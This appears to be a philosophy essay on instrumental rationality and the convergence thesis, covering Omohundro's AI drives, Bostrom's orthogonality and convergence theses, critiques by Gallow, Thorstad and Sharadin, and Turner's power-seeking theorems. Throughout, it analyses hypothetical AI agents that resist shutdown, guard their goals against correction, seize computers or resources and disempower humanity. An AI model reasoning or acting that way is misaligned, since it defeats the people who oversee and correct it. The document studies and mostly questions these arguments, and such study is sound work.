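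Enoch's answer seems right about reasons. But his objection is weaker against a modest claim about means than against Korsgaard's larger project, which also aims to derive morality from agency. We can easily imagine a creature that pursues its goals efficiently and does not care about morality. But if a creature weren't disposed to take any means to its supposed goals, it is unclear what would make them its goals. The regress argument suggests that even if such a shmagent wanted to avoid being an agent, that desire couldn't lead it to do anything about it.

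But agents can occasionally fail to take the means to their ends and still be agents, so the modest claim can't explain why Ana should buy a ticket on this occasion. Kolodny raised the same difficulty about coherence.

### Parts, preconditions and means

In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan rejects the assumption, which Anscombe, Korsgaard and Tenenbaum all make in some form, that means-end relations unify rational action. Suppose someone builds a toy house out of blocks for fun. In Sylvan's view, laying a block is part of building the house rather than a means to it, because someone who lays a block is already building the house. Buying the blocks and clearing a space are preconditions, which put a person in a position to start, and they aren't means either. Once we have sorted the steps into parts and preconditions, few remain for instrumental reasoning to explain.

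Sylvan also argues that treating one's own actions purely as means is a kind of alienation. A factory worker who sees no point in a movement of her hands except the wage has to manipulate herself into making it. Sylvan thinks rationality should not require this. People who are acting well see a small action as sharing in the value of the larger action it is part of.

The alternative is an order of things done for the sake of values. Someone who respects your privacy knocks before coming in. Her knocking is itself a way of respecting your privacy, rather than a means of bringing about as much respect for privacy as possible. People go to the fridge in order to get milk, but we can equally say that they go for the sake of getting milk. Sylvan treats the second description as more basic because "for the sake of" also covers acting for a person or a value, which "in order to" does not.

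Much of the argument about blocks depends on how narrowly we define "means". Most philosophers count parts and preconditions as means, as the Stanford Encyclopedia does. On that usage, Sylvan has distinguished kinds of means but has not shown that agents can do without them. The argument about alienation is also inconclusive. A patient who swallows a foul medicine only to get well sees no value in the swallowing, but she hardly seems alienated from it or less than rational.

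The privacy example is more successful. It shows that people can reason from an end to an action without aiming to produce anything, so a theory of agency that allowed only for producing states of affairs would misdescribe much of what they do. The example is less of a problem for goal-directed agents in the weak sense, because their goals are states of affairs by definition. Sylvan would presumably call Ana's ticket a precondition of her journey, but she needs it to board the ferry whatever we call it.

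## The view that convergence is only a prediction

Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) understand the convergence thesis as a prediction of what capable agents will do, which leaves open what they ought to do. Similarly, someone who plays chess against a computer can expect it to protect its queen. She only has to assume that the program selects moves likely to win and is good at finding them, not that it ought to win or that chess is worth playing. When these writers say that an agent has an instrumental reason to get money, we can take them to mean an explanatory reason. Money would serve the agent's goal, and an agent that is good at finding means will probably notice this and act on it. If they are right, we can predict that Sia will buy lamps whether or not counting sand has any value.

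### Omohundro's drives

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example was a robot whose goal is to play chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his talk on the paper, he called a system intelligent if it tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system.

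His argument begins with self-modification. If the robot makes its algorithms more efficient, it will play better in every later game. But if it accidentally changes its goal in the process, it will do badly by its present standards for the rest of its existence. So it would study its own workings and clarify its goals before changing anything.

The robot would also try to rid itself of irrationality. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis might drive in circles, wasting time and energy without ending up anywhere he likes better. Omohundro cites a theorem that an agent is open to losses of this kind unless it behaves as if it maximises expected utility. Evolution and markets select only against weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. A system that could inspect its own design would also have an incentive to remove weaknesses that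 nobody had exploited yet, if this didn't take too many resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is sceptical of arguments that optimisation turns every agent into an expected utility maximiser, although he assumes for his own purposes that agents are expected utility maximisers.

The other drives need less argument. The robot would try to stop anyone from turning it off, because it would then play no more chess. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that it would resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers as well as chess, since it would then play less chess. More computing power would improve its game, as would money for chess books and tutors. It might break into computers or rob banks to get them, because nothing in its goal counts against doing so. Omohundro thinks designers should counter these tendencies by giving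 such systems cooperative goals too.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says that if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play once someone has turned you off, "then you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". This "should" could be an "ought" of Finlay's kind, meaning only that a chess-playing robot won't play chess unless it stays on, even though it reads like a claim about normative reasons. To predict from this that the robot will try to stay on, we need to add that it tends to do what serves its goal, but not that it would be right to do so.

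Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls Omohundro's work pioneering but avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug that willpower can sometimes resist. We wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to fill in their tax returns. They fill them in to avoid trouble that would interfere with many of their other goals.

### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition leaves out good judgment about what to aim at, though *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that having many values is part of what keeps intelligence adaptive. Bostrom chose it because he wants to work out what different kinds of systems would do, and a system that falls short of some richer standard of rationality may still greatly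 influence the world.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, an intelligent agent might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or only to calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

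*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong reading, on which these combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible in any environment, from a weak one, on which each is possible in some environment. Bostrom writes about logical possibility, which fits the weak reading better. He does not claim all the combinations are equally likely or equally easy to build. He thinks an AI that wants to count sand would be easier to build than one with human values, but that is a separate claim about engineering.

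### Must a clever agent want what is good?

An opponent might argue that a sufficiently intelligent agent would form true beliefs about what is good, and that these beliefs would move it to act. Sia would then realise that counting sand is pointless, and stop. The Humean theory of motivation would block this argument, because on that theory no belief, even one about what is good, moves anyone to act without a desire. The theory of motivation doesn't imply the Humean theory of reasons, since someone could consistently hold that action requires a desire and that people have many normative reasons to do things they don't want to do.

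Bostrom thinks the Humean theory of motivation supports the orthogonality thesis, but that the thesis does not presuppose it. He describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if the theory were false:

- Beliefs can motivate, but a strong enough desire can outweigh them. Sia might believe that she ought to feed a hungry child and feel some inclination to do it, but go on counting because she wants to count so much.
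- Some beliefs motivate by themselves, but an agent could be arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring them. Sia might be brilliant at predicting tides and organising helpers but never form a belief about what is worthwhile.
- It might be possible to build a system that has nothing like human beliefs or desires but is still very good at achieving whatever final goal its designers choose.

An opponent who thinks that moral beliefs always override desires can reject the first suggestion. But to answer the second, she would have to show that skill at prediction and planning brings moral beliefs with it, and it isn't obvious why it should. The third suggestion is more speculative, though the system it describes might still be a goal-directed agent in the weak sense.

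Bostrom separates intelligence from full rationality with an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pleasures and pains, except that he is indifferent to any on a future Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day, although when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit argues that this preference is irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side, because the man could still be excellent at finding means to what he wants. An observer who knew about his indifference could predict, without deciding whether Parfit is right, that he would book a painful operation for a Tuesday, and perhaps that he would pay a large deposit to discourage himself from cancelling on the day.

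Bostrom treats morality the same way. Suppose there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understood them would be motivated to act on them. An agent might still be superb at means-end reasoning but lack some other faculty it needs to understand them.

### What the convergence thesis claims

If intelligent agents could have almost any final goal, it may seem impossible to predict what they will do. Bostrom suggests three ways of doing it. Observers might know which goal competent designers gave an agent. If someone made an agent by copying a human brain into a computer, it might keep that person's motives. Even without knowing much about an agent's final goal, they might be able to identify means that would serve most of the goals it could have. The convergence thesis is about such means, and it has two parts:

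1. Attaining certain things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations".
2. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things.

One way to write the first part is that, for a wide range of goals G and situations S,

pr(G | A has M in S) > pr(G | A lacks M in S)

where A is the agent and M is the thing in question, such as money. This can be true even if none of the goals is worth achieving. The second part says what agents will do, and Bostrom presents it as following from the first, though Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats the two as separate claims because an agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice the others for something useful.

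An agent whose only goal was to own nothing would have no use for money. As Sharadin points out, exceptions like this don't refute Bostrom's thesis, because it covers a wide range of goals, not every possible one.

As Tarsney states the predictive view, we can predict some of an agent's instrumental goals even if we know nothing about its final goals, as long as we expect it to be minimally instrumentally rational. He admits that expected utility maximisation is a substantive assumption, but it is not an assumption about the agent's final goals.

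### Five means to almost any end

The first means Bostrom proposes is survival. An agent whose goal extends into the future can often do more to achieve it by surviving. Most people also value survival for its own sake, but an artificial agent need not. Sia might avoid the incoming tide without fearing death, because nobody else would finish her count.

An agent is also more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so Bostrom expects agents to try to prevent those goals from changing. A sensible agent does change its instrumental goals whenever it learns of a better method. For software that can copy itself, keeping its final goals may matter more than survival. Sia could let the waves destroy her if a copy with the same goal were ready to take over, but not if the copy's goal were to count shells. Bostrom notes that agents might deliberately change their final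 goals in some cases, for example to convince others that they will keep a bargain. Philosophers also dispute whether having a goal gives an agent any reason to preserve it.

Bostrom's third proposal is cognitive enhancement, since an agent that reasons better and knows more will usually make better decisions. In formal models, the value of information is the expected utility of choosing well with the information minus the expected utility of choosing well without it. Suppose the harbour master knows whether tonight's ferry will get Ana to the island, and the ferry's success has no bearing on her chances in the rowing boat. There is a 0.9 probability that he will say yes, in which case she will take the ferry and end up with 9. There is a 0.1 probability that he will say no, in which case she will row, which is worth 5. The expected utility of asking him first is therefore

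0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6

Without asking, she would take the ferry, which is worth 8. His answer is therefore worth 0.6 to her, and she should give up no more than that to get it. Knowing the name of the ferry's captain is worth nothing to her if it would not change what she does.

Bostrom is more cautious here than Omohundro. An agent whose beliefs violate the laws of probability could lose money to a clever bookmaker, but if it doesn't expect to meet one, it may have little to gain by correcting its beliefs. Knowledge and intelligence can take more resources than they are worth. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a rock to attach to, and then digests part of its own brain. But Bostrom thinks cognitive enhancement would be extremely valuable to an agent with nearly unlimited goals that had a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, because it might then be able to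 shape the future as it liked.

Better technology, the fourth means, lets an agent get more of what it values from the same materials and energy. But an agent has to consider the resources needed to develop the technology and learn to use it, and who else would benefit. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers who expected the looms to make their skills worthless may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose them. Even an agent with no significant rivals, which Bostrom calls a "singleton", might avoid some inventions. For example, a world government might not want to develop technology that would make rebellion easier.

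Finally, Bostrom thinks that many agents would seek resources because, with advanced enough technology, matter and energy could serve almost any goal. Human beings gather much of their wealth to gain status, but an agent without a social life would still have this reason to gather resources. Acquiring them would also take very little effort once an agent could build self-replicating spacecraft. Even if the agent cared only about what happened on its home planet, it could use material from elsewhere to build defences or computers for better planning. It might keep acquiring resources even if it cared less about them the later it got them, because it would also care less about the later effort of getting them.

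Bostrom argues that even the goal of making 32 paperclips could lead to unlimited acquisition. After making them, the agent could use more resources to count them again and again. Suppose success is worth 1 to the agent, it is 99 per cent sure that it has succeeded, and each check reduces its remaining doubt to a tenth of what it was. The first check is worth 0.009 and the second 0.0009. If checking has no downside and there is nothing better to do, the agent will keep checking for ever. If each check means giving up 0.001 of value, it will stop after one. So the prediction depends heavily on the assumption that the agent gives up almost nothing to get and use resources.

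The prediction also depends on rivals, since an agent that starts late may find that others have already taken all the resources within reach. Bostrom says that nobody fully understands how agents would behave if they thought other superintelligences might exist, and that this may qualify his examples in important ways. He also doesn't claim to predict particular actions. We might be confident that an agent would try to obtain more energy but have no idea how.

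### Earlier arguments from common means

Long before Bostrom, philosophers had argued that some means are useful to agents whatever their goals are. Sharadin's first example is Kant. On one common interpretation, Kant argued that beings with limited strength and intelligence will sometimes need help, whatever their goals are. They therefore have an instrumental reason to want a world in which people sometimes help each other, and Kant used this to support a duty of beneficence. John Rawls argued that people would want certain "primary goods", such as rights and income, whatever their conception of a good life. He used this to work out which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own conception of a good life.

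Korsgaard tries to derive morality from agency, and as part of this she thinks that all rational agents have a reason to value their own capacity to set ends, whatever those ends are. Epistemic instrumentalists, who hold that reasons for belief are instrumental, say that believing what the evidence supports helps people achieve almost any goal. They use this to explain why the reasons to follow the evidence don't seem to vary with what a person wants.

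All these arguments are controversial. Sharadin calls them optimistic because their conclusion is that people have reasons to do what most of us already think is good. Bostrom's argument has a similar form, but he concludes that an agent might have instrumental reasons to take everything within reach.

The earlier arguments were mainly about normative reasons. Kant's argument, if sound, would still be sound in a world where nobody ever helped anyone, whereas Bostrom's prediction would be false if capable agents ignored the means he lists. Kant's argument also applies to beings who can't always manage alone, and Rawls had in mind people who are reasonable as well as rational. Bostrom's agent may not need help, and it may not be reasonable in Rawls's sense. Bostrom accepts that an agent calculating the digits of pi might promote human welfare while that was the best way to get more digits.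 He thinks its behaviour would change at once if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity.

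## Whether agents pursue what would be useful to them

Suppose the rowing boat had a 0.85 chance of getting Ana to the island. The ferry, with a 0.9 chance, would still be more likely to get her there, so a ticket would help her achieve her goal. But buying one has an expected utility of 8, and rowing would have 0.85 × 10 = 8.5. Ana should row, and an observer who expected her to buy whatever would help her reach the island would be wrong.

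Bostrom makes a similar inference from the first part of his convergence thesis, about what would help agents, to the second, about what they are likely to pursue. Whether we should accept this inference depends on explanatory reasons, which explain why an agent acts, so a reason to seize resources need not justify seizing them.

### Having something and pursuing it

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow divides Bostrom's thesis in two. The first part, which he calls the convergent instrumental value thesis, is that power, technology, resources and so on would probably be useful to an agent. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis proper, is that it will probably be rational for the agent to pursue them. Any argument that capable agents are dangerous by default depends on the second thesis, because the danger comes from what agents do.

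Ana's case shows how the two can differ. The table compares rowing with taking the ferry if somebody gives her a ticket.

| Chance of success by rowing | Expected utility of rowing | Expected utility of the ferry with a free ticket | What the free ticket is worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.85 | 8.5 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 9 | 0 |

When the boat's chance is between 0.8 and 0.9, Ana would use a ticket that somebody gave her, but she wouldn't pay 1 for it.

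In general, it is worth pursuing something only if

q × v > c

where q is the probability that the pursuit succeeds, v is how much better off the agent would be if it had the thing, and c is the cost of trying to get it. Even then, the agent might have something better to do. If something is useful, v is greater than zero, but this tells us nothing about q or c. Gallow's example is that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one. He values the time it would take more than he values the wealth, and he might well fail.

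He warns that people often hide this gap by saying that an agent "will be incentivised" to get something. They may mean only that it would be useful to have, which is easy to show, but then conclude that the agent will pursue it. Definitions of power can hide the gap too. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, then it is useful by definition, but so are birthday candles that come with no costs, and we shouldn't conclude that capable agents will collect those.

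Some people have suggested to Gallow that acquiring resources and technology would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligent agent than for us. He replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that the drawbacks will be small means assuming something about the agent's desires. If an agent could have almost any desires, we are not justified in assuming this.

This seems only partly right. If Sia cares only about her count, an action can be bad for her only by lowering her chance of finishing it. We can estimate that loss from ordinary facts, such as how long it takes to earn the price of a lamp, and greater skill would probably reduce it. But if she also wanted distant planets to stay as they are, mining them would still go against that desire, however skilled she became.

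Bostrom acknowledges that agents without easy ways of acquiring resources, or of turning them into something useful, may often find that it isn't worth investing in more. His boldest predictions are about an agent with mature technology and no rivals, for which he expects further resources to keep getting easier to acquire. For that agent, c may be so small that almost anything useful is worth pursuing. The inference is much less safe for the "many intelligent agents" in his official statement, some of which might find resources as hard to acquire as people do.

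### How far an agent would go

Even if an agent pursues something useful, it may not pursue much of it. Thorstad therefore distinguishes three claims. The first two, Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, are the two parts of Bostrom's thesis. The third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would likely pursue certain things to such a degree that their success would permanently disempower humanity, with catastrophic results.

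Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Very few people seek power over the whole world, and he thinks this is partly because most people don't find the prospect appealing. His desire for a salary supports Goal Pursuit, but it isn't evidence about whether he would go to catastrophic lengths.

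A common argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit starts from misalignment, roughly, having goals that are undesirable from a human point of view. According to this argument, people will soon deploy many misaligned artificial agents, which would be likely to pursue power until they had disempowered humanity. Thorstad objects that an agent would be misaligned if it placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, but this is no reason to expect it to take over the world.

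The argument needs a much stronger kind of misalignment, and Thorstad suggests two. An agent might care far too little about whether humans lose their power. Or it might care a good deal, but value some other goal so much that a feasible amount of success would outweigh humans' loss of power. Suppose an agent gives disempowering humanity a value of −1,000 and each beach it counts a value of 1. It would disempower humanity to count 1,100 more beaches, but not to count 900. If it stopped caring about beaches after the first 500, it would never disempower humanity to count them.

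Whether anyone will build agents like this is partly an empirical question. Stuart Russell imagines a system whose designers tell it to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and which gives everyone tumours to test drugs. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. Its answer suggests that designers may not have to spell out every exception, though Russell's example might lead us to think they do. But the answer is weak evidence about what a system would do during a long task, and a system might also understand why the plan is wrong but care very little.

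Still, Thorstad is right that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit does not follow from the other two claims. To defend it, we would need to know how strongly agents want what power would bring, compared with whatever else they want.

### Extreme resources compared with what

Gallow and Thorstad mostly challenge the move from usefulness to pursuit. Sharadin thinks the trouble starts earlier, because he doubts that extreme resources would promote almost any goal. He reconstructs Bostrom's argument as follows:

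1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of resources if and only if, and because, doing so promotes one of its goals.
2. Almost whatever its goals are, acting to acquire extreme levels of resources promotes them.
3. So, almost whatever its goals are, it has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of resources.

Sharadin accepts premise 1 but thinks premise 2 stops being plausible once we ask what promotion is. On his contrastive account, an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some other act. Premise 2 and the conclusion are therefore both incomplete.

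He shows why this matters with the example of a man called Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. So he has an instrumental reason to cook and eat people rather than poison. This is no cause for alarm unless Brett is likely to have only those two options.

Similarly, acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal. Sharadin thinks this is harmless, because agents will rarely have to choose between everything and nothing, and we could make sure they never do by guaranteeing every agent a basic income. It would be dangerous if almost every agent had a reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources. That would require extreme resources to promote almost any goal better than moderate ones do, which Sharadin thinks is false. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner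 shop right now, he is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. And if his goal were to belong to the middle class, acquiring extreme wealth would defeat it.

The argument depends mostly on whether extreme resources serve almost any goal better than moderate ones. If they did, agents would have a reason to prefer extreme resources however many other options they had, even if reasons are contrastive. On the contrastive account, however, showing that extreme resources are better than none is not enough to establish that they are also preferable to the amounts in between.

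The gum case is a good objection to the claim that almost every goal gives an agent a reason to acquire extreme resources. Bostrom introduces his thesis by saying that some objectives are useful for "almost any final goal", but in his official statement he writes only of "a wide range" of final goals. Extreme resources can serve a wide range of goals and still not serve a wide range of others, including buying gum. Sharadin replies that Bostrom would then have to show that superintelligent agents are likely to have goals that extreme resources would serve, whereas Bostrom set out to make no assumptions about their goals.

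Bostrom's own examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, for which more resources always seem useful. Sharadin answers with much the same distinction as Gallow, between having something and pursuing it. Even if an agent would do better with extreme resources, it may not do better by seeking them, because trying to acquire extreme resources is usually harder than trying to acquire moderate ones, and failure may be more devastating. Sharadin would happily have many millions of dollars, for example, but would rather not pursue them.

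This answer works less well for an agent that wants to calculate as many digits as possible. Suppose such an agent is certain to calculate a million digits if it uses only the computers it has. If it tries to seize all the computers in the world, it has a 1% chance of calculating a billion digits, and otherwise its owners will shut it down before it calculates any. On average, the attempt yields 10 million digits (1% of a billion). If the agent values every digit equally, it will make the attempt, although it will almost certainly fail. If its goal is just to calculate a million digits, it won't, because the attempt would reduce its chance of success from 100% to 1%. Sharadin's account of promotion is based only on how likely a goal is to come about, so it suits this limited goal better than one that an agent can achieve to a greater or lesser degree.

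Sharadin also considers the fit-based account, on which an act promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the agent wants. If he already has a million dollars, gaining another dollar doesn't make the world more like one in which he buys gum. Similarly, a world in which Sia owns a great deal doesn't match her goal of counting the sand any better than one in which she owns a little. According to Sharadin, having vast resources would improve the fit only if the goal itself involved them.

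This is correct, but it shows little about what agents will do. An account that leaves out Ana's ferry ticket can hardly reassure us about computers. Sharadin recognises that Bostrom could answer that resources make the goal more likely to be achieved, but argues that this would return us to the probabilistic account and its problems.

### Gum and paperclips

Bostrom's agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips seems to contradict the gum case. Both goals are modest, and a 33rd paperclip would add nothing, but Bostrom thinks the agent might never stop acquiring resources to check its count.

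One difference is that Sharadin wants his gum right now. Nothing he learns tomorrow could help him buy it today, so there would be no point in checking. The paperclip agent, by contrast, can replace a faulty paperclip whenever it finds one. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this agent to hoard resources or develop advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk.

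The cost of checking is even more important. Bostrom makes his prediction only on the condition that there is "no relevant cost" to the agent. With the same figures as before, an initial doubt of 0.01 that each check cuts to a tenth, the number of checks depends on what each one costs:

| Cost of each check | Number of checks |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 4 |
| 0.000000001 | 7 |
| 0 | no limit |

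Reducing the resources each check uses by a factor of a thousand adds only three checks. The agent would keep checking forever only if checks used no resources, or if the resources used by each new check fell as fast as its benefit. This could happen if the agent built a spacecraft that made copies of itself, because after the first launch it would gain more and more resources without further effort. But someone might notice the launch and try to stop the agent. If this added more than 0.01 to the risk of losing the paperclips, the agent would do better not to launch.

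Competing goals can have the same effect. All the checks together can't be worth more than 0.01 to the agent, because there is only that much doubt to remove. If it valued leaving the rest of the planet undisturbed at even 0.02, it would not disturb the planet to check its paperclips. So an upper limit on a goal doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop, but it does limit how much the agent will sacrifice. An agent that values every further digit of pi equally has no such limit, and enough digits could outweigh almost any competing goal.

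Sharadin suspects that instrumental reasons to acquire extreme resources, if they exist, are usually extremely weak. He also thinks it plausible that agents will have strong reasons to settle for moderate resources. The paperclip agent's reason to check a fifth time is weak, since the check is worth only 0.0000009. But even a weak reason is enough for an agent to act on if it has no reason not to. Sharadin doesn't keep checking his gum because he has other things to do, but the paperclip agent may not.

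### The limits on a subgoal

Ana wants a ferry ticket only for the crossing, so one ticket is enough. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) argues that instrumental goals also limit what an agent will damage in pursuing them. Its example is someone who cares only about baking one chocolate cake. He doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, but while he is getting cocoa powder, he has to be careful not to melt the oven or break the eggs, because he still needs them.

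They then imagine a chef whose only final goal is the long-term success of a restaurant. He doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so he avoids wasting anything that might be useful for other dishes. Several other chefs work there, so he leaves the eggs where they can find them. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost anything a chef might need to do. If baking one cake were his final goal, he might grab as much of these as he could. Because he is baking it for the restaurant, he tries to keep them available for everyone else.

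Wentworth and Lorell are right that a plan limits the subgoals within it. An agent that wants money only as a means will stop seeking it when seeking more would harm the end. But these limits protect only what the plan needs. They admit that the chef in their example might not mind harming a taxi driver in another city. A commenter on the post pointed out that the chefs cooperate because they share the same end. A plan also sets no limits beyond those its end requires. If an agent wants as many digits of pi as possible, its plan may need every computer there is, and seizing them all would then be within the plan's limits.

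Wentworth and Lorell then suggest building an AI system with no final goals at all. It would avoid interfering with the subgoals that are useful for many different ends, and so would mostly stay out of other agents' way. The same reader predicted that such a system would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and saw no reason why it would respect anyone else's goals. The reply was that the system would not do this if doing so interfered with other agents' plans, because it would be subject to constraints that many different goals share.

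However, the chef respects the other chefs' plans because their success helps the restaurant. If he stopped caring about the restaurant, he would need some other reason to leave them any eggs. Designers might be able to build a system that simply cares about not obstructing people, but it is unclear how this would differ from giving it a new final goal. Wentworth and Lorell present the idea as a research proposal and suggest ways to make the constraints precise. Even if it works, we can't use it to predict what an agent with an ordinary final goal will do.

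An agent may also pursue a subgoal beyond what its final goal requires if it starts to value the subgoal for its own sake. Thorstad describes an artificial agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. When it was somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. An observer who thought the agent wanted keys only to open chests would have expected it to stop collecting them once it had enough. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) argue that people often make a similar mistake when they specify what a system should aim at, by mixing their instrumental goals with their final ones. In their simple example, even slightly confusing the two leads to very poor results, judged by what people really wanted.

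## What can be predicted when the goals are unknown

We can describe an agent that would want extreme resources, such as one that wants digits of pi, or one that wouldn't, such as one that wants gum. But these examples don't show how common such goals are. Several writers have therefore treated an agent's goals as random, assumed that it chooses rationally, and calculated which acts it would probably choose. Here again, the reasons at issue are those that explain what an agent does.

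### Three islands

Suppose two ferries are about to leave. The first goes to island A, and the second goes to a harbour where passengers can change for either island B or island C. An agent cares only about which island it ends up on and likes no two of them equally, so it could rank them in six ways.

| Ranking, best first | Better ferry |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | First |
| A, C, B | First |
| B, A, C | Second |
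| B, C, A | Second |
| C, A, B | Second |
| C, B, A | Second |

An observer who knows nothing about the agent's preferences might treat the six rankings of A, B and C as equally likely. He should then expect the agent to take the second ferry with a probability of 4/6, even if it doesn't enjoy having a choice. The agent is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, and the same is true of A and C, but the first ferry goes only to A, so it is better only if A beats both of the others. If the second ferry led to a choice of nine islands, the first would be better in only a tenth of the rankings.

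### Turner's model of power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves results of this kind for a much larger class of choices. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding it. The model has a finite set of states, and in each state the agent chooses an action that takes it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function R assigns a number to every state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so if γ is 0.5, each step of delay halves a reward's value. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest total of discounted rewards.

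In the paper's main example, an agent can enter a left-hand room, a right-hand room or a permanent shutdown state, and it can't come back from any of them. The right-hand room has two positions, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left-hand room also has two, but the agent can stay in only one of them. It can visit the other but must then return.

Turner and colleagues think of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it as

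POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_{R∼D}[V\*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is a state, D is a probability distribution over reward functions, and V\*_R(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for R earns starting from s. E_{R∼D} is the average over reward functions, weighted by their probabilities in D. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step.

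Suppose D gives each state an independent reward that is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down receives the same reward for ever, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent in the right-hand room can stay in whichever position has the higher reward. The larger of two such rewards averages 2/3, so its power is 2/3. In the left-hand room, its power is about 0.61 if γ is 0.5, because it can occupy one of the positions only every other step.

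These figures depend on D. If it were certain that the agent would be rewarded only for being shut down, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore look for a comparison that holds for any starting distribution. They consider every way of reassigning a distribution's rewards among the states. One state has at least as much power as another for "most" reward functions, written ≥most, if at least as many reassignments give it more power than the other as give it less. The table of islands is a count of this sort, with four reassignments on one side and two on the other.

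Two further definitions are needed for the theorems. A visit distribution records how often a policy takes the agent to each state, with later visits discounted, and F(s) is the set of visit distributions available from s. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns everything in F(s′) into something in F(s). For example, the right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand room, which contains a copy of the shutdown state. In Thorstad's simplified presentation, the main results are:

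1. If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ).
2. Suppose that act a leads from s to state t, and act a′ leads from s to state t′. If F(t) contains a copy of F(t′), and the agent can reach the states beyond t and t′ only by choosing a or a′, then P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ).

P(s, a, γ) is the probability that act a is optimal in state s. States that leave more options tend to have more power, and acts that preserve more options tend to be optimal. So most reward functions, in the sense defined, favour the right-hand room over the left-hand one, and either room over being shut down.

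The second theorem does not follow from the first, because an act can lead to more power and still be less likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) discusses such cases, where seeking power is a detour. Suppose an express boat goes to a harbour with ferries to islands A and B, and a second boat goes to a harbour with a ferry to C and a longer route to A and B. If the islands' values are random numbers between 0 and 1, and delays matter only slightly, the second harbour has a power of about 3/4, the average of the largest of three such numbers. The first has a power of 2/3. But anyone in even a slight hurry will take the second boat only if C is the best island, which has a probability of 1/3.

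### From shutdown to takeover

In his dissertation, Turner predicted from these results that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent system an incentive to take over the world. The 2021 paper was more careful and only conjectured that agents who hardly discount the future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad objects that the theorems are about shutdown and options, whereas the danger is supposed to come from agents disempowering humanity. An agent might avoid shutdown without disempowering anyone. It might even lose options by disempowering people, since there would be fewer of them to deal with. The word "power" makes this gap easy to overlook, because an agent that puts itself in a better position to save the whales has gained power in Turner's sense. The argument would work if agents had to disempower humanity to avoid being shut down,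 but whether they had to would depend on their circumstances, which the theorems don't specify.

Thorstad also shows how to reverse the result about shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state in the original example with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move between freely but never leave. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room, so by the second theorem most reward functions favour entering it. If the original argument gives us reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown, this one gives us reason to expect them to enter Dreamland, and the danger would be easy to remove.

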